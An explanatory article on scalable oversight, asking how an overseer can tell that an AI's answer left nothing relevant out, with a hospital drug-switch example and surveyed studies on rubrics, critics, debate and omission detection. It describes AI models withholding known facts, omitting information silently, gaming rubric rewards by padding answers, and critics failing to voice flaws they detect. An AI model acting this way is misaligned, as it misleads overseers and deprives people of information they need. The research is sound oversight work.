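# Checking that an AI weighed considerations its overseer cannot list in advance

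## Why a checklist written by the overseer cannot show that nothing was missed

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise an AI that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor. The overseer is the person, or the trusted system standing in for one, who decides whether to accept the AI's answer or to reward it during training. The overseer has to watch for omissions as well as false statements. An answer can be entirely true and still lead to a bad decision because it leaves out a fact, and the overseer may never have heard of that fact.

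Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether to switch from one drug to a cheaper one for the same condition. The overseer lists what a good answer must discuss: price, efficacy, side effects and supply. Nobody at the hospital knows that the cheaper drug distorts a blood test the hospital relies on, but the AI finds a laboratory report showing this while researching the question.

Suppose the AI could give either of two answers. The silent answer covers price, efficacy, side effects and supply accurately, and recommends the switch. The disclosing answer contains the same material but also mentions the blood test, and recommends waiting until the laboratory has a different test. Both have full coverage, meaning that they mention every consideration on the overseer's list, so the overseer gives each four marks out of four. A consideration is any fact, argument or objection that could change which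 answer is best. If the marks serve as a training reward, the AI gets no more reward for the disclosing answer than for the silent one, and it would get less if the grader took off marks for length.

Adding "effects on blood tests" to the list would fix this one case, but only an overseer who already suspected the problem would think to add it. A rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, has the same limitation no matter how many experts have worked on it.

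### Correct answers and complete answers

Evidence that everything in an answer is correct need not be evidence that nothing relevant is missing from it. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) puts this difference in symbols, where P is the property that a solution must have and C is the set of candidates that an AI proposes.

- Correctness: ∀c ∈ C: P(c). Every proposed candidate has the property.
- Completeness: ∀x: P(x) ⇒ x ∈ C. Everything that has the property is among the candidates.

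In one of Yin's mathematics experiments, an AI system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose true answer was {0, 2}. The checker substituted 2 back into the problem and passed the answer because it worked. It did not test 0, because the system had not proposed it. Such an omission is easy to make. In the simpler equation a² = 2a, which has the same two solutions, dividing both sides by a leaves only 2. Repeating the substitution, however carefully, would not have exposed the missing solution. Yin exposed it by having an algebra program compute the whole solution set and compare it with the claimed one.

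Checking more points still cannot show that nothing was missed. Yin also tried a checker that tested sampled values on 20 problems, and it wrongly passed three answers. Each time, the sample did not include the missing value or the hole in the claimed range.

For the hospital, an answer is complete if no omitted consideration, or combination of them, would change the verdict. Two small drawbacks that are harmless alone might together tip the decision. Completeness is therefore a claim about everything the answer leaves out, so ticking off the points it mentions, however many there are, cannot establish it. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, and the laboratory report is one. But the report doesn't settle what the hospital should do. If the laboratory already plans to replace the test next month, the switch may be a good idea after all, so an overseer who has found one omission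 needs to keep looking.

Why can't the hospital do what Yin did, and compute the whole set? Because no program can generate every consideration that bears on a drug purchase. Yin builds this limit into a scale called Verification Autonomy Levels, which grades a checking method by the source of its standard and by what a pass guarantees:

| Level | What the check rests on | What a pass guarantees |
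|---|---|---|
| L0 | The AI's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules drawn from the text of the problem | A match with those rules |
| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as a measurement or a known answer | Correctness |
| L3 | A formal definition that a program can decide | Completeness for one property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness within that domain |
| L5 | A universal checker | Completeness for any question; no such checker can exist |

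Diagnosis, fact-checking and legal analysis go no further than L2, because whether their answers are true depends on an open world that nobody has formalised. The hospital's question has the same limit for the same reason.

A checklist can still reach L3 for the items it contains. Yin used the Alvarado score, a clinical rule with eight inputs for suspected appendicitis, to check an AI's diagnoses. When a patient's record lacked some of the inputs, the checker reported a range of possible scores. For one patient, the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support the AI's firm diagnosis. So a checklist can catch omissions that its author foresaw, but the Alvarado score cannot show whether the AI missed a relevant fact outside its eight inputs.

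Yin's experiments are small and use one family of models. The checking system did not improve accuracy. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 mathematics problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. The argument about completeness follows from what substitution and sampling are, so it does not depend on these results.

The evidence suggests that this asymmetry matters quite a lot in practice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and asked AI models to review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After the researchers subtracted the models' false alarms on clean keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for extra items and 0.09 for omissions, and they could not rule out a true rate of zero for omissions. They attribute the gap to the fact that a reviewer can challenge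 an extra item directly but has to redo the author's search to find a missing one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges were similarly close to chance at detecting facts missing from clinical notes.

The hospital example is realistic. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases from real consultations between doctors and specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers counted omissions against a list of 4,249 possible actions that specialists had rated beforehand, so the figure leaves out any omitted action that was not on the list.

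### Finding, saying and weighing

When the AI's answer doesn't mention the blood test, the overseer doesn't know what kind of failure has occurred, or whether the AI is at fault. It helps to ask separately whether the AI found the consideration, whether it said so, and whether the consideration affected the answer.

If an AI never opened the laboratory report, more reading might fix the problem. If it read the report and left it out, more reading won't help, because it needs a reason to mention what it found. Weighing the report is separate from both reading and mentioning it. The AI might mention the blood test in its last paragraph and recommend the switch exactly as it would have otherwise. Or the blood test might be the real reason it recommends against the switch, while its written answer discusses supply. In that case, every stated reason could be true and the advice could even be sound,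 but the overseer would still be wrong about why the AI gave it.

The overseer can see only the considerations the AI mentions in its answer. To learn whether the AI found others, the overseer can ask the same question in a setting where it has less reason to hold back. To learn whether a consideration affected the recommendation, the overseer can remove the report that raises it from the AI's reading material and see whether the recommendation changes.

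*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gives a real case of a model finding something but not saying it. Gringras, a physician, wrote 22 pairs of medical scenarios, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, the patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and cannot find anyone to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded responses, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the matching case.

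Without the doctor's version, a grader could not have told withholding from ignorance. Llama 4, a model from Meta, did badly in both versions, so its omissions could come from either. Across the five models that Gringras could compare, one AI grader scored answers to patients 0.22 points worse on omissions than answers to doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4, and another scored them 0.38 points worse. The paired prompts also differ in tone and clinical detail, so the gap cannot show which feature of the patient's message led the models to leave information out. Unlike Opus's open refusal, the answer that omits the cheaper drug gives no sign that the model is withholding anything.

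It is not enough for an AI to mention a consideration if the reader then fails to weigh it. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that doctors with AI assistance often dropped valuable recommendations the AI had given them.

### Informed oversight

A smarter overseer may not solve this problem. jessicat (2016) explains why in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. An agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y), but B actually cares about U(y), the true value of the output. If B(y) is an estimate of U(y) that A cannot improve on, A gets the highest reward by doing what is really best. This fails when A knows something about y that B does not, which can happen even if B is smarter, because A "may think thoughts B does not" while producing y.

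The entry's first example is a large Sudoku with many valid solutions. A finds one and hands over only some of the filled-in squares. B wants to reward those squares if they belong to some full solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions disagree with A's squares, which doesn't show whether A's squares can be completed in some other way. B lacks only the particular solution A found. The hospital's overseer may likewise be a far better pharmacologist than the AI but not have opened the same report.

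The Sudoku case has an easy solution, according to a comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* (another copy of the entry). A can justify its squares by showing the rest of the grid, and B can reward it for doing so. The entry's other example is harder. B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages but cannot detect such messages, so it has to give every cat picture the same score, much as the hospital's overseer gave both answers four out of four. A cannot offer a short proof that a picture is clean, because no such proof exists, although someone who has found a message can prove that a picture is bad.

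"Nothing relevant is missing" is the same kind of claim as the one in the cat-picture example. The comment therefore recasts the problem as one of drawing out the arguments against an answer from whoever knows them. It also warns that if the same AI chooses the answer and is rewarded for informative remarks, it has an incentive to choose answers about which there is a lot to say.

jessicat considers letting B watch A think, but objects that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works.

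The obvious remedy is to reject whatever the overseer does not understand. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the drawback in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. A policy of refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do." An AI under that policy can save its overseer time, but it can't do better than the overseer's own judgement would allow. Christiano also thinks competition makes the policy hard to maintain, since developers who accept such proposals will pull ahead of those who don't.

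A further difficulty, and a more serious one for omissions, is that the overseer can reject an answer only for what it contains. The answer that doesn't mention that the cheaper drug interferes with the test is easy to understand, so it passes. The answer that does mention it might include a paragraph of unfamiliar chemistry explaining why, and a strict overseer who rejected the answer under the rule because of that paragraph would be penalizing disclosure.

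One could instead try to build an overseer that knows everything the AI knows. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a property of this sort "ascription universality". A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer with that property relative to the hospital's AI would already know about the blood test. It is an open question whether large teams of people with AI assistants could ever have it.

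Other proposals accept that the judge, meaning whoever gives the verdict, usually knows less than the AIs being judged, and they try to give someone a reason to point out what the judge might miss. A critic is an AI that looks for flaws or omissions in another AI's answer. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it, with no opponent present. In debate, two AIs argue before the judge and each is rewarded for winning, so an AI arguing against the cheaper drug would have a strong reason to bring up the blood test.

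## Scoring an AI against a written list of considerations

If someone else has already written about the question, a trainer can turn that text into a list, so the overseer doesn't have to write one. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety research, tries this as a training method called "reasoning coverage". The method is meant for questions without an answer key, such as philosophical ones, where the trainer has only human writing of mixed quality.

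### Reasoning coverage

The trainer lists the considerations in a human text about the question. Call this list L. The model then answers the same question, and its reward is the fraction of L that its answer y mentions:

coverage(y) = |{c ∈ L : y mentions c}| / |L|

Suppose a purchasing manager at the hospital has written a memo recommending the switch to the cheaper drug. The memo discusses price, efficacy, side effects and supply, so L has four items. An answer that discusses only price and supply scores 2/4, or 0.5. The silent answer and the disclosing answer both score 4/4, even though the disclosing answer also mentions the blood test and recommends waiting.

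The usual alternative is imitation (supervised fine-tuning), which trains the model to give a high probability to the words of the human text. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the memo leaves out becomes less likely. A model that imitated the memo would become less likely to write about blood tests and more likely to recommend the switch, which is a problem if the manager was wrong. The coverage reward uses the memo's considerations and ignores its conclusion, so it doesn't penalize the model for adding a point the manager missed or for reaching the opposite conclusion from the same points. A badly argued text can still be useful for training if it contains some good considerations.

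But training doesn't reward the extra point either. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose the silent and disclosing answers each score 1 and the other two answers in the group score 0.5. The average is 0.75, so training favours the silent and disclosing answers equally. If every answer in the group scores 1, training doesn't favour any of them.

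The reward might still encourage disclosure indirectly. The model can't see L, so a good way to cover it is to think of as many considerations as possible, and the blood test might be among them. The post's results fit this idea. Its training questions came from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind), a collection of books, and highly cited research papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The post reports "very large improvements" on other subjects and other measures of truth-seeking, and attributes them to much longer reasoning, which prompting alone had not produced. The trained model even began to write its answers as forecasting reports with explicit probabilities, although the training did not involve forecasting.

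The training seemed to make the model better at brainstorming considerations, but did not obviously improve its judgement. The post also describes adding a second round of training on forecast accuracy, intended to teach the model to weigh the considerations it had gathered. This round used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The combination worked poorly, and the post recommends choosing one method or the other according to the task. In a broader comparison, training on one measure of truth-seeking was useless or harmful on others about half the time, and no training set-up improved accuracy on forecasting questions. The post also reports that models raise fewer opposing considerations once a user has stated an opinion. It presents all of these findings as preliminary.

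*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) computes the same fraction, but an AI judge draws up the list from details in the prompt the model has to reason about. Coverage makes up a third of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the model reasons from the evidence towards an explanation. If the hospital had pasted the laboratory report into the prompt, the blood test could have been on the list even if nobody there had read the report, but this method doesn't help when the AI finds the report on its own.

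### Rubrics written by experts

A group of experts can write a better list than one manager's memo. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large test of this kind for medical conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test. Each conversation has its own rubric. National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives a total of 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Completeness is the largest category, with 39% of the criteria.

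Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. In the guide's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is nervous about starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, but loses 8 if it invents clinical information. The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and has neither of the listed faults, so it scores 22/22.

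A perfect score means that the answer contains everything the physicians listed as desirable and none of the faults they listed. They could list omission itself as a fault, with 8 points off for leaving out an important risk, but the judge would have to know about the risk to apply the penalty. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges are poor at noticing missing facts.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while AI models from April 2025 scored 0.49. The physicians probably knew many of the points they didn't write down, since it's hard to believe they knew only an eighth of what a good answer should contain.

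*PRBench* (2025) applies the same approach to law and finance. Its instructions to experts required the criteria together to be "thorough enough to cover all aspects of a perfect response", and it reports 93.9% agreement between experts on the validity of the rubrics. That agreement is good evidence that the listed criteria belong, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

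### When the rubric becomes the reward

OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but developers also use rubrics of this kind as training rewards. Training then favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They wanted to know whether the grader was giving undeserved points or the rubric was rewarding the wrong things.

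With a weak grader, the model increasingly earned points it did not deserve. Among the medical criteria for which the grader had newly given credit, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the training runs, about a third of the undeserved credits were for answers that met only some of a criterion's requirements.

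However, using the stronger grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics is for including something in the answer, while only 8.6% is for checking its truth or penalising faults. They suggest that this imbalance explains the result, though their evidence is correlational and they ran each training set-up only once.

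*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a result that is more troubling for an overseer worried about omissions. The researchers trained a different small model on medical rubrics, and its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for "appropriateness" fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge assigned that score using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

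The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. Under a simple sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming one more item without any analysis raised it by 7.3. So even if the hospital's overseer had put the blood test on the list, the AI could leave it out and make up the lost points by adding something trivial.

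The paper's remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give full credit for a group if the answer meets every criterion in it, and none otherwise. Each group also has a clause that cancels its credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, appropriateness reached 36.8 and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. Making the answers 42% shorter under the old reward hardly helped (27.1), so length was not the main problem.

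That still leaves appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes the remaining gap to points still adding up across groups, which is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers merged the entire list into one all-or-nothing group, so that no item could make up for another, appropriateness was practically the same, at 36.9. Some of the loss may come from what the rubrics leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspected. The untrained model's score is also high partly because of its cautious answers, which fail most of the ordinary criteria.

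Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Dropping criteria at random can't help with the blood test if it isn't on the original list, since every subset lacks it too.

### Rubrics that grow during training

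The list can also change while the model trains. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric and add criteria to it at every step. For each question:

1. The current model writes eight answers, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
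2. Another AI, the extractor, compares the answers in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader scores the answers against the old and new criteria together, and the trainer updates the model.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true value of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let g_U be the training update that the true value would produce and g_R the update that the rubric produces. Then

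‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S · ‖w_I‖₁

where S depends on the model and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the weights on the missing criteria. Each true criterion that the extractor adds lowers the limit on how far wrong the update can be. Nobody can calculate that limit in practice, because w_I consists of the weights on criteria that nobody has listed.

The method improved results on most tests. Compared with training on the human-written rubrics alone, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. On the researchers' own expert questions, the score against human-written criteria rose from 39.2 to 41.5. An extractor that saw one answer at a time did nearly as well on the expert questions (40.9) but worse on GPQA-Diamond (33.6%). These tests measure general quality,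 so they don't show how often the new criteria caught an important omission.

The extractor's instructions forbid it from adding a criterion that neither answer in a pair contained: "Do not use your own knowledge to introduce new criteria". Unlike a fixed list, though, the extractor can add a criterion for the blood test if a single answer mentions it, and answers that omit it will then score lower. Suppose each of the sixteen answers independently has a 5% chance of mentioning the test. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, so training can pick up a disclosure that the model makes only rarely. If the model never mentions the test, whether because it never opens the report or because it has learned to leave such things out, the chance is zero.

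The extractor also has to identify the blood test as important. Rezaei and colleagues discuss two answers about using limewater to detect carbon dioxide. They count one answer's remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a merit, and the other's remark that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid as clutter. An extractor without information about how much the hospital relies on the blood test could easily mistake the test for clutter too.

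An extractor should do better with more information. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches the web and writes long research answers. Before training, their system searches the web for each question, and an AI writes criteria from the results. These criteria stay on the list throughout training and can include points that none of the model's answers contain. During training, the system adds more criteria by comparing groups of answers and the pages the model found. Some of these penalize tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. This stage of training raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, though the growing list of criteria was only one part of the stage.

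To keep the list short, the system discards any added criterion on which all the answers get the same score. This makes sense for training, because such a criterion doesn't separate better answers from worse ones. But if every answer omits the same consideration, they all fail the criterion for it, so the system may discard the criterion the overseer would most want to see. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead uses the model's errors to revise the criteria, while keeping the requirements the original rubric was meant to express.

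In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) look directly for points that the answers lack. In a step called "completeness probing", a model writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion on the current list. A separate AI reviewer, which sees the question and the answer but not the list, suggests what the answer still needs. Another AI turns the relevant suggestions into new criteria. A reviewer that did not know about the hospital's laboratory report might still ask whether the cheaper drug interferes with any laboratory tests, since drugs sometimes do. An AI that had read the report would then have a reason to mention the report.

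Tkachenko and colleagues found that scores from their rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing method did. This agreement doesn't measure whether the reviewer finds points that experts miss. A valuable criterion that no expert had thought of would not improve the agreement and might reduce it.

### What lists are good for

Lists are still useful in practice because they set a minimum that people can check. If side effects are on the hospital's list and the AI's answer doesn't mention them, the overseer can send the answer back without knowing pharmacology, and a colleague can repeat the check. Lists can also expose gaming if the trainer withholds some of them from training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected the fall in appropriateness using physicians' criteria that the model had not trained on.

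Pooling lists from several authors covers more considerations. If each author independently has a 20% chance of thinking of a point, ten authors will all miss it only about 11% of the time. *RubricHub* (2026) automates the pooling by having an AI merge separate rubrics into a master list. But a longer list can give a model more easy points, and Tkachenko and colleagues warn that extra criteria make grading more expensive and scores noisier. Their system keeps the best of five AI-written drafts and adds only those criteria from the other four that the best draft lacks.

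The calculation for ten authors also assumes that their lists are independent, which drafts from a single AI model are not. The overlap between lists can help estimate how many points are still missing, but this estimate can also mislead if all the authors have the same blind spot. Choosing authors who know different things is therefore better than simply adding more. Ten pharmacologists might all overlook the blood test, which a technician from the hospital's laboratory would probably have listed.

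## Asking a second AI what was left out

The overseer doesn't need to know about the blood test if someone else can point it out. A laboratory technician could, but an overseer with thousands of answers to check can't call in a technician for each one. A second AI is cheaper, and the overseer can give it the same documents and ask what the first AI's answer leaves out. Whether this works depends on how well AI models detect omissions.

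### Spotting a gap

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the easiest version of the task. It gives a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asks it to list the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences, and proposed software changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. An ordinary program can find every deletion by comparing the two texts line by line.

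The 14 language models in the study often failed to identify lines that had been deleted from a text. Their scores combine the share of the missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that really are missing, so a model can't do well by copying out the whole poem. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40.0 on the software changes. Models were much better at finding additions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the software changes.

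Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) picks out the words that matter for the word it is working on. Attention can pick out a stray line from Harry Potter, but not a line that has been deleted. To test this explanation, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a human reader too.

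These models date from 2025. A current model that can run code could write the comparison program, but that wouldn't help the hospital, which has no complete answer to compare with the AI's.

Newer models still often miss omissions when they have no original to compare. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 pictures whose makers had edited out an essential part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right about 98.5% of the unaltered pictures but only 54.2% of the altered ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 99.8% and 46.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the altered pictures, recognising the absence in 70.1% of them. All nine models missed it in 73 pictures, when fewer than one such picture would be expected if their misses were independent. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if the models missed different things.

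Missing reasoning is closer to the hospital's problem than missing lines or parts of pictures. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took AI-written explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and altered each by removing a critical premise or step, adding a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. They then asked models whether the explanation contained an error. In a test with 50 explanations of each type and five attempts at each, the detection rate was 100% for contradictions, 95.6% for inventions and 28.4% for omissions. More than half of the omissions went undetected in all five attempts, so asking the same model again is not much of a remedy. In single attempts, six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught between 30% and 68% of omissions.

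People showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues showed each of 800 participants one explanation. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invention and 39.4% of those with an omission, as well as in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Those who overlooked an error trusted the AI about as much as those who had read a sound explanation. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

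A lower detection rate for omissions isn't always a failure, since writers leave out obvious steps all the time. The point matters for Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, who deleted a required step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models passed 78% to 99% of these solutions:

| Judge | Solutions passed with a step deleted |
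|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 95.3% |

The smaller Qwen model passed nearly everything, so its figure means little. The results for Gemma-4-26B are more informative. It objected to 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact, but to only 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones. It could object, but it rarely did so because of a missing step. Madiraju adds that passing a solution with a deleted step can be defensible, because the judges had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often work out the missing step from the others.

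The overseer can calculate a yearly saving from the price per pill if the hospital's AI leaves that step out. But no reader can work out from a drug's price, efficacy, side effects and supply that it distorts a blood test. Madiraju's pass rates may mostly concern omissions that a reader can fill in, so they are a poor estimate of how often a judge would miss the effect on the blood test. Fox and colleagues' clinical notes are a better guide, because a reader usually can't reconstruct a fact about a patient that is missing from the note.

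### Making a list before looking at the answer

Fox and colleagues found that their judges performed close to chance when asked whether anything was missing from a note. They tried to improve the judges by changing the wording of the question, the format of the answer and the number of votes, and by using a program to search for better prompts. These changes affected how often the judges said something was missing, but barely improved their ability to tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one.

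It helped to replace the question with a procedure:

1. An AI reads the transcript of the consultation and lists the facts that it establishes.
2. For each fact on the list, an AI checks whether the note contains it.

The second step has a model check whether a particular fact is present, which models are good at, rather than look for what is missing. Fox and colleagues built one version that checks each fact separately, and it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that does the whole procedure in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. The single-prompt version was also allowed more reasoning than the ordinary judges, which may explain some of its lead over them. Neither version worked when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note under a different heading.

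Even the better detection rate leaves most omissions undiscovered. Suppose that three answers in ten leave out something important and that a checker performs as well as the single-prompt version did. If it raises an alarm, the chance that something is missing goes up from 30% to about 72%. If it raises none, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.631) / (0.3 × 0.631 + 0.7 × 0.938) ≈ 0.22

So an alarm is well worth following up, but silence brings the chance down only from 30% to 22%.

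The hospital could use the same procedure. It would give a second AI everything the first had read, but not the first AI's answer, and ask it to list the findings that bear on the switch. The laboratory report would be among the documents, so the blood test would have a reasonable chance of being on the list. Unlike the written lists discussed above, this one would be made after reading what the first AI read. But if the first AI found the report in a search that nobody recorded, the second AI won't have it.

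Rewording the prompt sometimes helps too. When Park and colleagues gave a model a prompt that described the possible types of error, including omission, it caught 79% of omissions instead of 31%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%. Better wording probably helped here and not with the clinical notes because a missing step leaves a visible gap in a short argument, which a model told to look for gaps can find, whereas a clinical note still reads well without the patient's allergy.

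### Critics that put an objection into words

A specific objection is more useful to an overseer than a warning that something is wrong. If the second AI writes "the cheaper drug distorts a blood test", the overseer knows which document to open and whom to ask.

In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, using criticism written by people. The models' criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote better criticisms. They also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller ones at criticising their own work.

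Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell a flawed answer from a good one with its ability to state the flaw. Their results suggested that even large models knew of problems that they couldn't or didn't put into words. A critic may therefore fail to report a problem it has found, just as the AI it checks may. An overseer could get at some of this knowledge by also asking the critic for the probability that the answer is flawed. A high probability with no written objection would be a reason to look further.

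Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code by hand and described them, and the training rewarded the model for finding these and other bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. A person working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

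Invented omissions are harder to reject than invented bugs. A programmer can run the code and see that nothing goes wrong. But every answer leaves out nearly everything, so a critic that must find an omission always can, and the omission may be real. If the critic points out that the hospital's answer doesn't discuss the colour of the pills, the overseer can't dismiss the point by checking the facts, and has to judge whether the colour matters.

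Critics can also correctly judge that an answer is bad but give the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that tests for this. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or explained what is wrong with it. A model that reviews a solution gets one score for saying whether it is flawed and another for identifying the flaw the expert found. One part of the dataset consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a computer program without identifying what is wrong with it.

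Suppose the hospital's critic recommends against the switch because supplies of the cheaper drug are unreliable. Scoring only the verdict would count this as a success, because the hospital should wait. But the hospital would then find a second supplier and go ahead. Scoring the critic's reason would expose the mistake. However, like the comparison with expert-written rubrics that Tkachenko and colleagues used, this method gives a critic no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts overlooked.

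### A critic, a judge and five pairs of models

Whoever receives the criticism has to decide what to do with it. In training, this judge will often be an AI as well, and a weaker one than the AIs it has to judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes such a judge more accurate. Their protocol works as follows:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
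2. The same strong model, in the separate role of critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. The proposer and the critic each write an opening speech, without seeing the other's.
4. Each writes a second speech, having read the first ones.
5. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules whether the solution is correct.

The comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution and there is no critic. Neither protocol makes a model defend a position it would reject. Earlier studies often assigned the consultant a side, so half the time the judge heard a model argue for a wrong answer it would have rejected, which made consultancy look worse than it needs to.

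The problems were 976 programming problems, with hidden test cases that show whether a program is correct, and the 120 visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that always rules "correct" is 70% accurate. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for the judge's handling of correct solutions and one for its handling of incorrect ones. The judge that always rules "correct" gets 0.82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

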